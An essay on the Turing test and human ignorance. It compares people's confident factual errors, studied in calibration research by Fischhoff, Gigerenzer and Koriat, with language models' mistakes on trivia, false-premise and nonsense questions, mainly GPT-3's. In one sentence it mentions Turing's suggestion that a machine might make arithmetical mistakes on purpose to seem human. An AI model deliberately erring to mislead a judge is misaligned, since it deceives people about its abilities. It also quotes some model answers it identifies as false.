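# Human ignorance, confident errors and the Turing test as a measure of language models

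## The imitation game and the kinds of answer a factual question can get

The Turing test is a conversation by text in which a judge tries to tell a hidden machine from a hidden person. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced it as the "imitation game" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He offered it as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too meaningless to discuss. The judge may ask about almost anything, including plain facts. If the judge asks for the capital of Australia and the machine answers "Sydney", the answer is wrong, because the capital is Canberra. But many people would make the same mistake, so it is unclear whether the answer is a failure or a good imitation.

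The mistake is familiar. Martín-Luengo, Zinchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults*, remark in passing that many people will name Sydney as Australia's capital with high confidence, but they did not measure this. DJS Research's *Shocking Poll Discovers Many Britons Clueless About World Geography* (2012) describes a travel agent's survey of 1,318 British adults. In the agent's own write-up, *Average Briton Can Only Name 4 Capital Cities*, Sydney comes third among the wrongly named capitals, after New York and Glasgow. The agent had told people to write down a city whether they knew the answer or not, so the ranking mixes real beliefs with guesses.

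### Turing's rules and what counts as passing

Turing starts with a parlour game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, and the woman tries to help the interrogator guess right. Turing then asks what will happen when a machine takes the man's part. The interrogator is now usually called the judge, and "witness", a word Turing also uses, means either hidden player.

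The judge sees only typed answers, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that tone of voice gives no help. Turing wanted to keep physical abilities out of the contest, so witnesses may boast about their strength or beauty, but the judge cannot ask them to prove it. He also thought that the woman's best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. A truthful answer to a factual question can still be wrong, because a woman who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so. The machine therefore competes with someone who has ordinary gaps in her knowledge and ordinary false beliefs, and who reports them sincerely.

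Turing's criterion compares two error rates. Will the judge "decide wrongly as often" with a machine in the game as with a man and a woman? That does not fix any particular number. If men managed to fool the judge in four games out of ten, a machine would have to do it in four out of ten as well. (Later in the same paper Turing restates the game with a man in the woman's seat, and tests today usually just set a machine against a person.)

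The number that people tend to remember comes from a different passage, where Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this is a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion. It is also a fairly low bar. A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so one who is right 70% of the time is still doing clearly better than chance, and the machine is winning only three games in ten.

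Modern experimenters have mostly wanted a stricter standard. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, kept Turing's five minutes but dropped his 70% figure. The judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then says which one is human. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine, and it passes if that rate is not significantly below 50%. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that judges who paid no attention would also produce 50%, so every machine would pass. They therefore included ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could catch a weak imitator. The judges could, as ELIZA won only 23% of its games. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, won 73%.

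The game also has a two-party form, in which the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Turing says that examiners already use this form, "with the player B omitted", under the name of *viva voce*, to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. Jones and Bergen give two reasons to think the three-party form is harder for the machine. The judge can compare the machine directly with a real person, instead of with a mental picture of how people talk, and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

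In the two-party form, a judge can call everybody human, so 50% is no longer the obvious mark to beat. A better benchmark is how often judges accept real people as human. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the best version of GPT-4 convinced judges in 49.7% of conversations. Human witnesses convinced them in only 66%, so GPT-4 had to match that figure rather than 50%.

### Why a language model can produce the fact or the mistake

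A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage. To answer a question, it uses the conversation so far and any written instructions to compute a probability for each possible next token, selects one, and repeats. Developers usually train it further with feedback on its answers, but it first learns to predict text, which does not by itself separate what is true from what people commonly write. A model predicts better if it has picked up the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which many texts state, but also if it has picked up patterns from the many texts that mention Sydney and Australia together, including some whose writers had the capital wrong.

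Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) show both outcomes in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*. They put together 42 questions about capitals in which the tempting wrong answer is the largest city, such as Chicago instead of Springfield for Illinois. A language model computes its prediction in a series of layers, and they compared the probabilities of the two cities at each layer. The larger city was more probable at every layer in GPT-2, the smallest model they tested, while the capital was more probable at every layer in Llama-3.1 405B, the largest. In OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, the larger city led in the middle layers and the capital overtook it later. On 20 further questions with no tempting wrong answer (Paris against Marseilles, for instance), all three models gave the capital the higher probability at every layer.

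These were base models, without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so a model trained only to predict text can evidently give either the popular mistake or the fact. Hu and colleagues emphasise the difference in size. But GPT-2 is also much older than the other two, and the three learned from different collections of text, so size may not be the whole explanation.

Current models don't give the Sydney answer unless somebody instructs them to. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) prints two replies. One, from a model with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), roughly a thousandth of Llama's 405 billion, is Canberra. The other, from a model trained with the paper's own method, also begins with Canberra, but adds that it is the largest city in the country, lies on the northern coast and has over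 three million inhabitants. All three additions are false, and it is hard to imagine a person who knows the capital making all three mistakes.

### Four replies and three kinds of question

A witness can respond to a factual question in four ways: give the right answer, give a wrong answer with no sign of doubt (a confident error), decline to answer (an abstention), or challenge the question itself.

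All four kinds of answer appear in Turing's own specimen dialogues, if requests and small problems count as questions. The witness finds the mate in a chess position. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing does not comment on the error, though he suggests later in the paper that a machine might make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. The witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying, "I never could write poetry." When an examiner argues that Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to a winter's day, since Christmas is one, the witness replies, "I don't think you're serious", and explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

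Real replies don't always fit these categories neatly. "Sydney, I think, but don't quote me" is wrong without being a confident error, and it sits somewhere between an error and an abstention. The categories are still useful, because a score that records only right and not right omits most of what a judge would notice. *General knowledge norms* (Wertgen and Richter, 2023) reports 72,277 responses to general-knowledge questions from 512 people in Germany, most of them students. Of these responses, 37% were right. Almost 36% of the rest were wrong answers and the others were blank, which works out at roughly 23% wrong and 40% blank overall, so the most common outcome was no answer. A machine that got the same 37% right and answered wrongly everywhere else would match the participants' accuracy but sound very different from them.

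Studies of this kind give participants little room to challenge a question. Nelson and Narens (1980), in *Norms of 300 General-Information Questions*, from which the German list derives, told 270 American undergraduates to write a one-word answer or, if they were sure they did not know, the word "NEXT". These two options are enough because every question on the list is answerable, meaning that it makes sense and has a correct answer. A judge in a Turing test can also ask two other kinds of question.

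A false-premise question is meaningful but assumes something untrue. For example, "Who was president of the United States in 1600?" assumes that the country already existed. A nonsense question, such as "Which side of Thursday is heavier than seven?", is grammatical but meaningless, so nothing would count as an answer.

How good a reply is depends on the kind of question. If the question is answerable, the right answer is best, "I don't know" is honest, and challenging the question would be odd. If the question rests on a false premise or makes no sense, any straightforward answer is a mistake, and the correct reply says what is wrong with the question. "I don't know" is harder to evaluate in these cases. It asserts nothing false, but it suggests there is something to know, and a judge cannot tell from it whether the witness saw the problem.

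### Whether an answer is correct, and whether a person would have given it

Any of these replies can be judged separately on whether it is correct and on whether a person would have given it. Correctness depends on the facts and not on who is speaking, while human-likeness depends on what some group of people believe and say, so the facts affect it only as far as those people know them.

The standard in the imitation game is human-likeness. Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give "answers that would naturally be given by a man", and he does not add that they should be true. He also does not treat a wrong answer as damning. By a theorem of mathematical logic, there are yes-or-no questions that a given machine must either answer wrongly or fail to answer, but Turing warns his readers against feeling superior: "We too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves". Someone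 who asks a machine for the capital of Australia before booking a flight judges the answer by its correctness, and has no reason to care how many people would make the same mistake.

The two standards often agree, which makes them easy to confuse. Nelson and Narens found that 91.5% of their students could name the capital of France, so "Paris" is both correct and what a person would say. An answer can also fail both standards. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reproduces a small model's reasoning about which city the Sydney Opera House is in, a question that contains its own answer. The model rejects Sydney, which it calls "the capital", and settles on Petersham, a suburb of Sydney. If "the capital" means the capital of Australia, as it seems to, the model makes a common human mistake about the capital in the same passage as a mistake about the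 Opera House that almost nobody would make.

| | Many people would give this answer | Few or no people would give it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Paris, as the capital of France (91.5% of students in Nelson and Narens) | Aconcagua, as the highest mountain in South America (none of the same students) |
| Incorrect | Sydney, as the capital of Australia (a common confident error, according to Martín-Luengo and colleagues) | Petersham, as the city of the Sydney Opera House (a model's answer in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*) |

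The Aconcagua entry is based on 270 undergraduates at two universities on the American west coast, who failed to produce the name around 1980. Students in Argentina would presumably do far better, and for them the name would belong in the left-hand column. Whether an answer is correct does not depend on who is asked, but whether a person would have given it does. "Would a person have said that?" is therefore always a question about a particular sort of person, and the answer is usually a percentage.

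The psychologist Asher Koriat has measured both standards on the same set of answers. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, gave people questions with two options and sorted the questions by how the group had responded. He calls a question "consensually wrong" when a clear majority picks the wrong option. Koriat (2019), in *Confidence judgments*, reanalysed the answers of 120 people to 108 questions, half of them consensually wrong, and scored every answer against both the truth and the majority choice. People's confidence had almost no correlation with being right (0.05) and a modest one with agreeing with the majority (0.25). An ordinary quiz would have a smaller share of consensually wrong questions, so the first figure is a poor guide to how well people judge their own knowledge in general. But the results suggest that a popular mistake can seem natural in conversation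 because the people who make it tend to be sure of it.

One can also ask a language model to apply the two standards separately. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a model reports whether a claim is true and also estimates what percentage of people on Earth would answer "true". In one example, a user says that Erdenet is the capital of Mongolia. The model correctly identifies Ulaanbaatar as the capital, but it has much less evidence for the percentage. It assumes that half the world has basic knowledge of geography and answers 50.

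## How often people are sure and wrong about facts

Some people are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how common such confident errors are by asking people general-knowledge questions and having them say, after each answer, how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches the share of answers they get right.

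Suppose a person says they are 80% sure of each of a hundred answers. If 80 are right, the person is well calibrated at that level. If only 65 are right, they are overconfident by 15 percentage points, and if 90 are right, they are underconfident by ten. A person can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who guesses at every two-option question, says "50%" each time and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated. A well-calibrated person may also be unable to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who says "70%" about everything and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but you can't use their confidence to pick out the wrong answers. Psychologists call the ability to be surer of right answers than of wrong ones "resolution".

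### Answers that people called certain

In *Knowing with Certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) focused on answers that people were certain were right. In their first experiment, some people completed a sentence, such as "Absinthe is a ...", and then gave the probability that their answer was right. Others judged the probability that a single statement was true, or chose between two answers. The form of the question made some difference, but answers that people called certain were still wrong about 17 to 30% of the time.

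On a percentage scale, 99% and 99.99% look much alike, so people in the later experiments gave odds instead, which have no upper limit. The second and third experiments asked which of two causes of death was more common, and the third explained in more detail what odds mean. People still gave very high odds of being right on answers that were often wrong.

The fourth experiment used general-knowledge questions again, with 42 people and 106 items. Answers that participants gave 100:1 odds of being right should have been wrong about once in 101 times, but 20% were wrong. At odds of 1,000,000:1, 6% were wrong. Participants had some idea of which answers were safer, since those given longer odds were right more often, but a 6% error rate justifies odds of only about 16:1.

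Perhaps people use big numbers loosely, and "a million to one" just means "I'm pretty sure". Fischhoff and colleagues tested this by offering participants a bet on every answer to which they had given odds of 50:1 or more. The participant would pay a dollar for each of these answers that was wrong. For each of them, right or wrong, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and two red ones, and pay the participant a dollar if it was red. The chance of drawing a red chip is 2 in 102, or 1 in 51, which is also the chance of error at odds of exactly 50:1. Anyone who believed their own odds should therefore have expected at least to break even.

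Most people were willing to play, even though a player with fifty answers, 80% of them right, would have lost ten dollars and won back about one. Some may have accepted for fun or to be agreeable. But the bet did not require anyone to understand odds of a million to one, and people who did not mean their numbers could easily have declined.

Fischhoff and colleagues attributed this overconfidence to how people treat their memories. People tend to treat an answer that comes to mind as if they had looked it up, when they have often put it together from fragments. Someone who says "Sydney" may never have read that Sydney is Australia's capital. They may have inferred it from remembering the Opera House, the harbour and the fact that Sydney is the largest city. The inference happens quickly and the result feels like a memory, so they don't question how reliable it is.

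### The objection that the questions were tricky

How overconfident people look depends a great deal on where the questions came from. Quiz writers don't pick facts at random, and "What is the capital of France?" is a dull question for adults. When Koriat needed misleading questions for his 2008 experiment, he drew on earlier research, citing the 1977 paper by Fischhoff and colleagues as an example. If a list contains unusually many misleading questions, people will look overconfident on it even if their confidence suits the questions they normally face.

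Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, turned this objection into a theory and tested it. They agree that people infer many of their answers, and cite an estimate, taken from people who thought aloud, that direct recall and simple logic settle only about 19% of general-knowledge questions. But they argue that people have a fairly good idea of how reliable an inference is. Asked which of two German cities is larger, a person might use the fact that only one has a football team in the top division. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, that clue pointed to the larger city 91% of the time, so a person who relied on it and felt about 90% sure would be well calibrated. People look overconfident when question-setters favor the exceptions. For example, a question-setter is more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north,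 which nearly everyone gets wrong (the answer is Rome), than to ask the same about Berlin and Rome, which is easy.

The same reasoning applies to Canberra. Assuming that a country's capital is the city you have heard most about works for France, Britain, Japan and many other countries but not for Australia, which is a good part of why Australia turns up in quizzes.

To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students in Konstanz two sets of questions. The first had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the second, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. On the general-knowledge questions, the students were right 52.9% of the time with an average confidence of 66.7%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. On the city pairs, they were right 71.7%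 of the time with an average confidence of 70.8%, so they were not overconfident.

Confident errors were also rarer on the city pairs. Of the answers that students marked as 100% certain, 27.6% were wrong on the quiz questions and 9.2% on the city pairs. In a further experiment, 97 new students were overconfident by about 14 to 16 points on the quiz questions and 2 to 4 points on random city pairs, depending on the response scale.

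The students also judged their overall score more accurately than their individual answers. After 50 quiz questions, they estimated how many they had got right, and on average they were off by about one. They seem to have known that they had got several answers wrong without knowing which ones.

Critics replied that the city questions were easier. People generally look more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect, so the random sample might have removed the overconfidence just by raising the scores. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) had enough data to check this. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, they collected results from 95 groups of people who had answered selected questions and 35 groups who had answered representative ones, which researchers had drawn at random from a defined class, such as all the countries in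 the world.

| | Selected questions (95 groups) | Representative questions (35 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Answers right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Overconfidence on hard sets matched for difficulty | 10 points | 5 points |

Average confidence was the same in both columns, and only the share of right answers differed. We would expect this if people make the same inferences about both kinds of question and question-setters favour the cases where those inferences fail. The bottom row is a partial answer to the critics. When Juslin and colleagues compared selected and representative sets on which people got about 65% right, overconfidence was still twice as high on the selected questions. But people were still overconfident by five points on the hard representative sets, so difficulty also made some difference.

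They suspected that much of this remainder came from the confidence scale, which runs from 50% to 100% on two-option questions. Average confidence can't be lower than accuracy when people get half the answers right, or higher than accuracy when they get them all right. Small errors in using the scale will therefore look like overconfidence on hard sets and underconfidence on easy ones. In a subset of representative samples from their own laboratory, a set that was ten points harder showed about six points more overconfidence. After they corrected for the ends of the scale and a related statistical problem, the figure was about two points.

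The students were wrong on 9.2% of the answers about cities that they marked as certain. Some of these errors may be on answers they were less sure of and marked 100% by mistake. Since the scale stops at 100%, a mistaken mark there can only be too high, so people may be truly certain and wrong somewhat less often than this rate.

People who are well calibrated on average can still make the occasional confident mistake. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* (2026) reports a survey of trainee anaesthetists on a subject in their own field. They were right on 80.9% of the items but said they were confident of only 64.2% of their answers, so as a group they were underconfident. Even so, 9.2% of their confident answers were wrong, and about half of the trainees made at least one confident error in 13 items.

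The claim that people are overconfident about facts in general is weak, because most of the apparent bias came from how the questions were chosen. This objection doesn't weaken the claim that people are often sure and wrong on tricky questions. A Turing test judge has no reason to choose questions at random and may well prefer tricky ones. If so, the higher error rates on tricky questions better predict how a human witness would do.

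### How often people answer when they don't know

Most of these experiments forced people to choose an answer. In conversation, people can also say they don't know, and general-knowledge norms give some idea of how often they do. These norms are lists of questions with the share of a group that answered each one correctly. In the German norms by Wertgen and Richter, when people didn't give the right answer, they gave a wrong one almost 36% of the time and left the question blank the rest of the time.

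Coane and Umanath (2021), in *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, allow the same calculation for Americans who were mostly over 55. Their 421 questions drew right answers 33% of the time and wrong answers 20% of the time. The participants replied "don't know" to 36% and "don't remember" to 11%. Wrong answers therefore make up 20 of the 67 percentage points that were not right, or about 30%. (Testers of language models calculate the same share and call it the hallucination rate.)

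A figure of roughly a third in two quite different groups is a useful rough guide, but it hides large differences between questions. In the American data, the share of people who answered wrongly ranged from none to 82%, depending on the question. The figure presumably also depends on what people think the researcher wants. Coane and Umanath gave no guidance on when to say "don't know" and when to say "don't remember". A person who says "don't remember" is claiming to have known the answer once.

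Wrong answers to general-knowledge questions are usually unsure guesses, and confident errors are concentrated in questions with a tempting wrong answer. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2023), people rated their confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions and to short reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. When they got a general-knowledge question wrong, their average confidence was below the middle of the scale. When they got a puzzle wrong, they were as confident as when they got a general-knowledge question right.

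The German data show a similar pattern. Wertgen and Richter found that average confidence in the answers to a question was strongly correlated with the share of people who knew the answer (0.93, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), but that participants were fairly confident of some of their wrong answers. Participants also estimated how many of a hundred fellow students would know each answer, and their estimates were too high for the questions that almost nobody could answer. People apparently find it hard to imagine how little others know, even when they don't know the answer themselves.

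### Mistakes that many people share

The norms by Nelson and Narens measured what students knew in 1980. Tauber, Dunlosky and colleagues (2013), in a revision called *General knowledge norms*, asked a new generation of American students nearly all of the same questions, and added confidence ratings and a list of the most common wrong answers. The study included 671 students, according to *Kent State Research Shows Surprising Shifts in U.S. Knowledge* (2013), the university's own account, though each saw only some of the questions.

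Some of the wrong answers were common. The blogger Neuroskeptic picked out several from the revised norms in *How USA General Knowledge Has Changed, 1980*. They appear below with one from *The Spanish General Knowledge Norms* (Duñabeitia, Griffin and colleagues, 2016), a study in which 294 students were asked 132 of the questions.

| Subject of the question | Right answer | Shared wrong answer | Share who gave it |
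|---|---|---|---|
| Country that uses the yen | Japan | China | 45% (Spain) |
| Country whose capital is Baghdad | Iraq | Afghanistan | 30% (United States) |
| Country whose capital is Budapest | Hungary | India | 21% (United States) |
| Mountain range that contains Everest | Himalayas | Appalachians | 12% (United States) |
| Layer of fat on a whale | Blubber | Flubber | 7% (United States) |

The wrong answers are often related to the right ones. Of the 294 Spanish students, 134 connected the yen with Japan and 133 with China. The other 27 named another country or said they didn't know. China made up 83% of the replies other than Japan. A person who doesn't know which country uses the yen still knows that it is somewhere in East Asia and chooses the largest country there. Afghanistan is a similar error, since American students of the time had grown up with news of wars in both countries.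 "Flubber" sounds like the right answer, and Neuroskeptic wonders whether Budapest suggested Buddhists. Among the rarer errors, seven of the Spanish students named Holmes as the author of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and another seven named Shakespeare.

What people commonly know depends on time and place, and presumably their common mistakes do too. In 1980, 87% of American students could name Tonto, the Lone Ranger's companion in the radio and television series, and only 7% knew that Baghdad was the capital of Iraq. By 2012, few could name Tonto and many more knew Iraq's capital. Knowledge also varies with age. Coane and Umanath mention a set of questions on which younger adults scored about 35% and older adults over 60%.

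*HQ Trivia Asked An Australian Question And Nobody Knew The Answer*, a 2018 report by the Australian site Press Start, describes what happened when the phone game HQ Trivia asked its players for the capital of Australia. In this very large but informal sample, about 1.1 million players got it wrong and 251,000 got it right, so fewer than one in five chose Canberra. Random guessing among the game's three options would have done better. The players must have had some information that led them away from the right answer, probably the fame of Sydney and Melbourne.

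### Why confidence follows the majority

HQ Trivia did not ask its players how sure they were. Koriat's work suggests that players who chose the popular wrong answer would have been more confident, on average, than those who chose Canberra.

Koriat's interest in this began with a 1975 study, which he describes in his 2008 paper. He gave people pairs of opposites from languages they did not know, such as "chou" and "mei", and asked which word meant "beautiful" and which "ugly". They were right 58.1% of the time, a little better than chance, perhaps because some sounds suit some meanings. Surprisingly, they could also tell when they were likely to be right. They were correct on 54% of the pairs they called wild guesses and 66% of those they felt best about. They had never learned these words, so their confidence must have come from something other than memory of them.

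A follow-up in 1976 found that people's confidence followed the popular answer, even when it was wrong. The study included many pairs on which most people chose the wrong meaning. If people could sense the truth, they should have felt less sure when they agreed with the majority on those pairs, but they felt more sure. Their confidence had looked like insight earlier only because the popular answer was usually right.

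The 2008 experiment applied the same test to general knowledge. Koriat gave 41 students at Haifa 105 questions with two options each, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. A clear majority (at least 28 of the 41) chose the right answer on 35 questions and the wrong one on 13. Neither answer had a clear majority on the other 57. On the 13 questions that a clear majority got wrong, the students were right 22.9% of the time, but their average confidence was 69.2%.

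On those questions, the students who were wrong were also surer than the ones who were right. For each person, Koriat calculated a correlation between confidence and correctness, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when people are more confident in their right answers. It was 0.47 on questions that most people got right, close to zero on those that divided the group, and −0.24 on those that most people got wrong. So on a misleading question, a person's confidence is mild evidence against their answer. Koriat found the same pattern in both halves of the group when he divided it by overall score, so it was not limited to the less knowledgeable students.

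The students did not know one another's answers, so they could not have been following the crowd. Koriat proposes that each person's confidence depends on internal signals that happen to correlate with an answer's popularity. One such signal is speed. People take an answer that comes quickly as more likely to be right, which is a sensible rule for most questions. In the experiment, the majority's answer came faster whether it was right or wrong, and the students trusted speed in both cases.

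Another signal is how well the thoughts that come to mind agree with each other. Koriat assumes that people in the same population draw on much the same stock of considerations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of what people might recall about Australian cities favours Sydney as the capital and 20% favours Canberra, and that each person recalls three things at random and goes with the majority. About 90% of people will then say "Sydney". Of those, 57% will have recalled three things that agree, and will feel no conflict. Of the 10% who say "Canberra", only 8% will have had that experience, and the rest will have overruled a thought in favour of Sydney. The popular answer therefore also feels more settled, and these figures would be the same if Sydney really were the capital.

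Koriat could not observe these thoughts directly, so he asked the students all the questions a second time. A person whose considerations mostly agree should choose the same answer again, while a person whose considerations conflict may switch. The students did repeat the popular answers more consistently than the unpopular ones.

In later work, Koriat (2018) used questions that ranged evenly from those nobody gets right to those everybody does. People were most confident on questions that nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong, and less confident in between. The rule people rely on works well in ordinary life, where most widely held beliefs about everyday facts are true. It fails when nearly everyone has the same wrong answer, because people then feel about as sure as they do when nearly everyone is right.

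## GPT-3's answers to trivia and nonsense, and how people answer such questions

In July 2020, the software engineer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 trivia, false-premise and nonsense questions. OpenAI had recently opened the language model to a limited group of testers. Lacker described the results in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). He typed in questions, read the answers and commented on what he thought a person would have said. Despite the title, his test had no hidden person and no judge who had to decide which of two witnesses was human.

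### Lacker's questions

GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text. Lacker therefore began each session with OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, a list of five questions with their answers, so that GPT-3 would continue in the same form. The questions included who was president in 1955 and who won baseball's World Series in 1995. All five questions made sense, and the answers were full sentences with no sign of doubt.

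GPT-3 did well on ordinary trivia. It correctly answered that Thomas Jefferson was president in 1801, that Toledo is in northwest Ohio and that Capablanca beat Lasker to become world chess champion. When Lacker asked for the abilities of Darius, a character in the video game League of Legends, GPT-3 listed one twice, a mistake he thought a person might also make. He rated it above human level on such questions and advised against using obscure trivia to tell a machine from a person.

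GPT-3 did much worse on questions with a false premise. It answered that the president of the United States was William Penn in 1700, Richard Bennett in 1650, James I in 1620 and Elizabeth I in 1600. Lacker called these "good guesses" in a sense, since each governed something connected with the future United States around that time. GPT-3 also named the New York Yankees as the winners of the 2021, 2022 and 2023 World Series, none of which had taken place yet.

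GPT-3 answered nonsense questions without objection. It answered that the sun and a blade of grass each have one eye, that Lacker's foot has two, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that there are three bonks in a quoit. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

Some of these mistakes are much more human than others:

| Question | GPT-3's answer | Would a person plausibly give it? |
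|---|---|---|
| The abilities of a video-game character | The right list, with one item twice | Yes, as a slip |
| The number before 10,000 | 9,099 | Perhaps, in a hurry |
| What is left in a box of two shoes after adding a pencil and removing a shoe | A shoe | Perhaps, by forgetting the pencil |
| The winner of the 2023 World Series, asked in 2020 | The New York Yankees | Only as a prediction or a joke |
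| The US president in 1600 | Elizabeth I | Hardly ever |
| The heavier of a toaster and a pencil | The pencil | Only by misreading |
| The number of eyes on a blade of grass | One | Only as a joke |

GPT-3's answers about early presidents contain a mistake that a person with the same knowledge of history would be unlikely to make. Many people are unsure when the United States began, and some of them might say "George Washington" when asked who was president in 1600. But someone who can connect Richard Bennett, a governor of colonial Virginia, with the middle of the seventeenth century almost certainly knows that Virginia had no president then.

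The right-hand column of the table is guesswork, and so were Lacker's own comparisons. GPT-3 got four out of five questions right about which of two things is heavier, and he thought a human would be "pretty close to 100%", but he didn't test anyone. This matters because his main advice is for a judge to ask nonsense questions and see whether the witness responds as a human would, and the judge can only do that by knowing how humans respond.

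### Whether GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied to Lacker that the prompt was the problem. GPT-3 continues a document, and after five confident answers the most likely continuation is a sixth. Cammarata added two examples of nonsense and an introduction saying that the AI answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then began to flag questions like those it had answered for Lacker.

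*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a longer trial of the same idea, with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and correctly treated 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible. The only nonsense question it missed was how to calculate the volume of a square, which people ask in earnest online. Of the seven sensible questions it misjudged, five were ones nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. GPT-3 had learned a reply for nonsense but none for sensible questions it couldn't answer, so it used the nonsense reply for both.

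Other errors suggest that GPT-3 relied partly on the wording. It first called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense, apparently because every example in the prompt that began with "How" was nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the prompt fixed this. A further check, not counted in the 29 out of 36, used eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples. GPT-3 called six of them nonsense, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" and "Where do people learn to play piano?" The experimenter kept rewording questions after a failure, so six out of eight is not a fair error rate, but someone who understood these two questions would probably not reject either.

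The argument started again in June 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender published some of GPT-3's answers to absurd questions in *The Economist*. They had asked, for example, for the world record for walking across the English Channel. Hofstadter concluded that there was a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath the model's flashy surface. A user of the discussion site LessWrong called "rictic" replied with a prompt much like Cammarata's. He flipped a coin each time to decide whether to ask a real question or a nonsense one, and GPT-3 reliably told them apart. He also pointed out that the Channel question was less absurd than it looked, because a refugee had walked most of the way through the Channel Tunnel in 2015.

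This was a good reply to the claim that GPT-3 could not make the distinction at all, but a warning makes the task much easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one question in 10,000 in ordinary text is nonsense. To be 80% sure that a question is nonsense, a reader needs evidence that favours nonsense by about 40,000 to 1. If a coin flip decides whether the question is nonsense, and the reader knows this, evidence of 4 to 1 is enough. A crude clue, such as two words that rarely occur together, could supply that much, and noticing it takes little understanding.

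The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was using a clue of roughly this kind to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones. If so, it would reject questions that were odd but meaningful. He also thought "yo be real" was a poor label, since people might say it in reply to any question they couldn't be expected to answer. His prompt therefore offered three options: the answer, "I don't know" for meaningful questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense.

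GPT-3 rejected some meaningful questions. It replied "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. The questions are odd, but the first takes only a little counting, and the answer to the second is obviously yes in many cities. GPT-3 also replied "I don't know" to some very easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Of the questions it did answer, it got five right and two wrong. Davis concluded that it told the three categories apart better than chance but not reliably, and noted that his sample was very small.

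Neither side tested enough questions to settle much. A success with one prompt shows that a model can do something, but a model that fails may have done better with another prompt. Still, the errors on rainbows, pianos and muses all support the same conclusion, and Davis predicted the errors in his test before he ran it. GPT-3 seems to have had a real but crude sense of which questions were peculiar. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later in 2022, apparently handled Hofstadter and Bender's examples without any special prompt.

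### Children, adults and silly questions

Psychologists were asking people nonsense questions long before GPT-3, mostly to learn how far courts could trust child witnesses. In 1980, Hughes and Grieve reported that young children almost always answered bizarre questions without asking what they meant. Twenty years later, Amanda Waterman, Mark Blades and Christopher Spencer found that whether children answered depended heavily on the form of the question.

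In the first experiment in Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2000), *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, children aged five to eight heard sensible and nonsensical questions. Half of each kind were closed (yes-or-no) questions and half were open. The children tried to answer three-quarters of the closed nonsense questions but only a small share of the open ones. Waterman (2024), in *From the archive*, gives "What do feet have for breakfast?" as an example of an open question. Children were much more likely to call a question like that silly or say they didn't understand it.

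Three weeks later, the same children had to judge whether each question was sensible or silly, and they were nearly always right. A child who answers a silly question has therefore not necessarily been fooled by it. Adults expect an answer, "yes" costs nothing, and the child may think of the whole exchange as a game. (The consensus among the children, Waterman recalls, was that jumpers are angrier than trees.)

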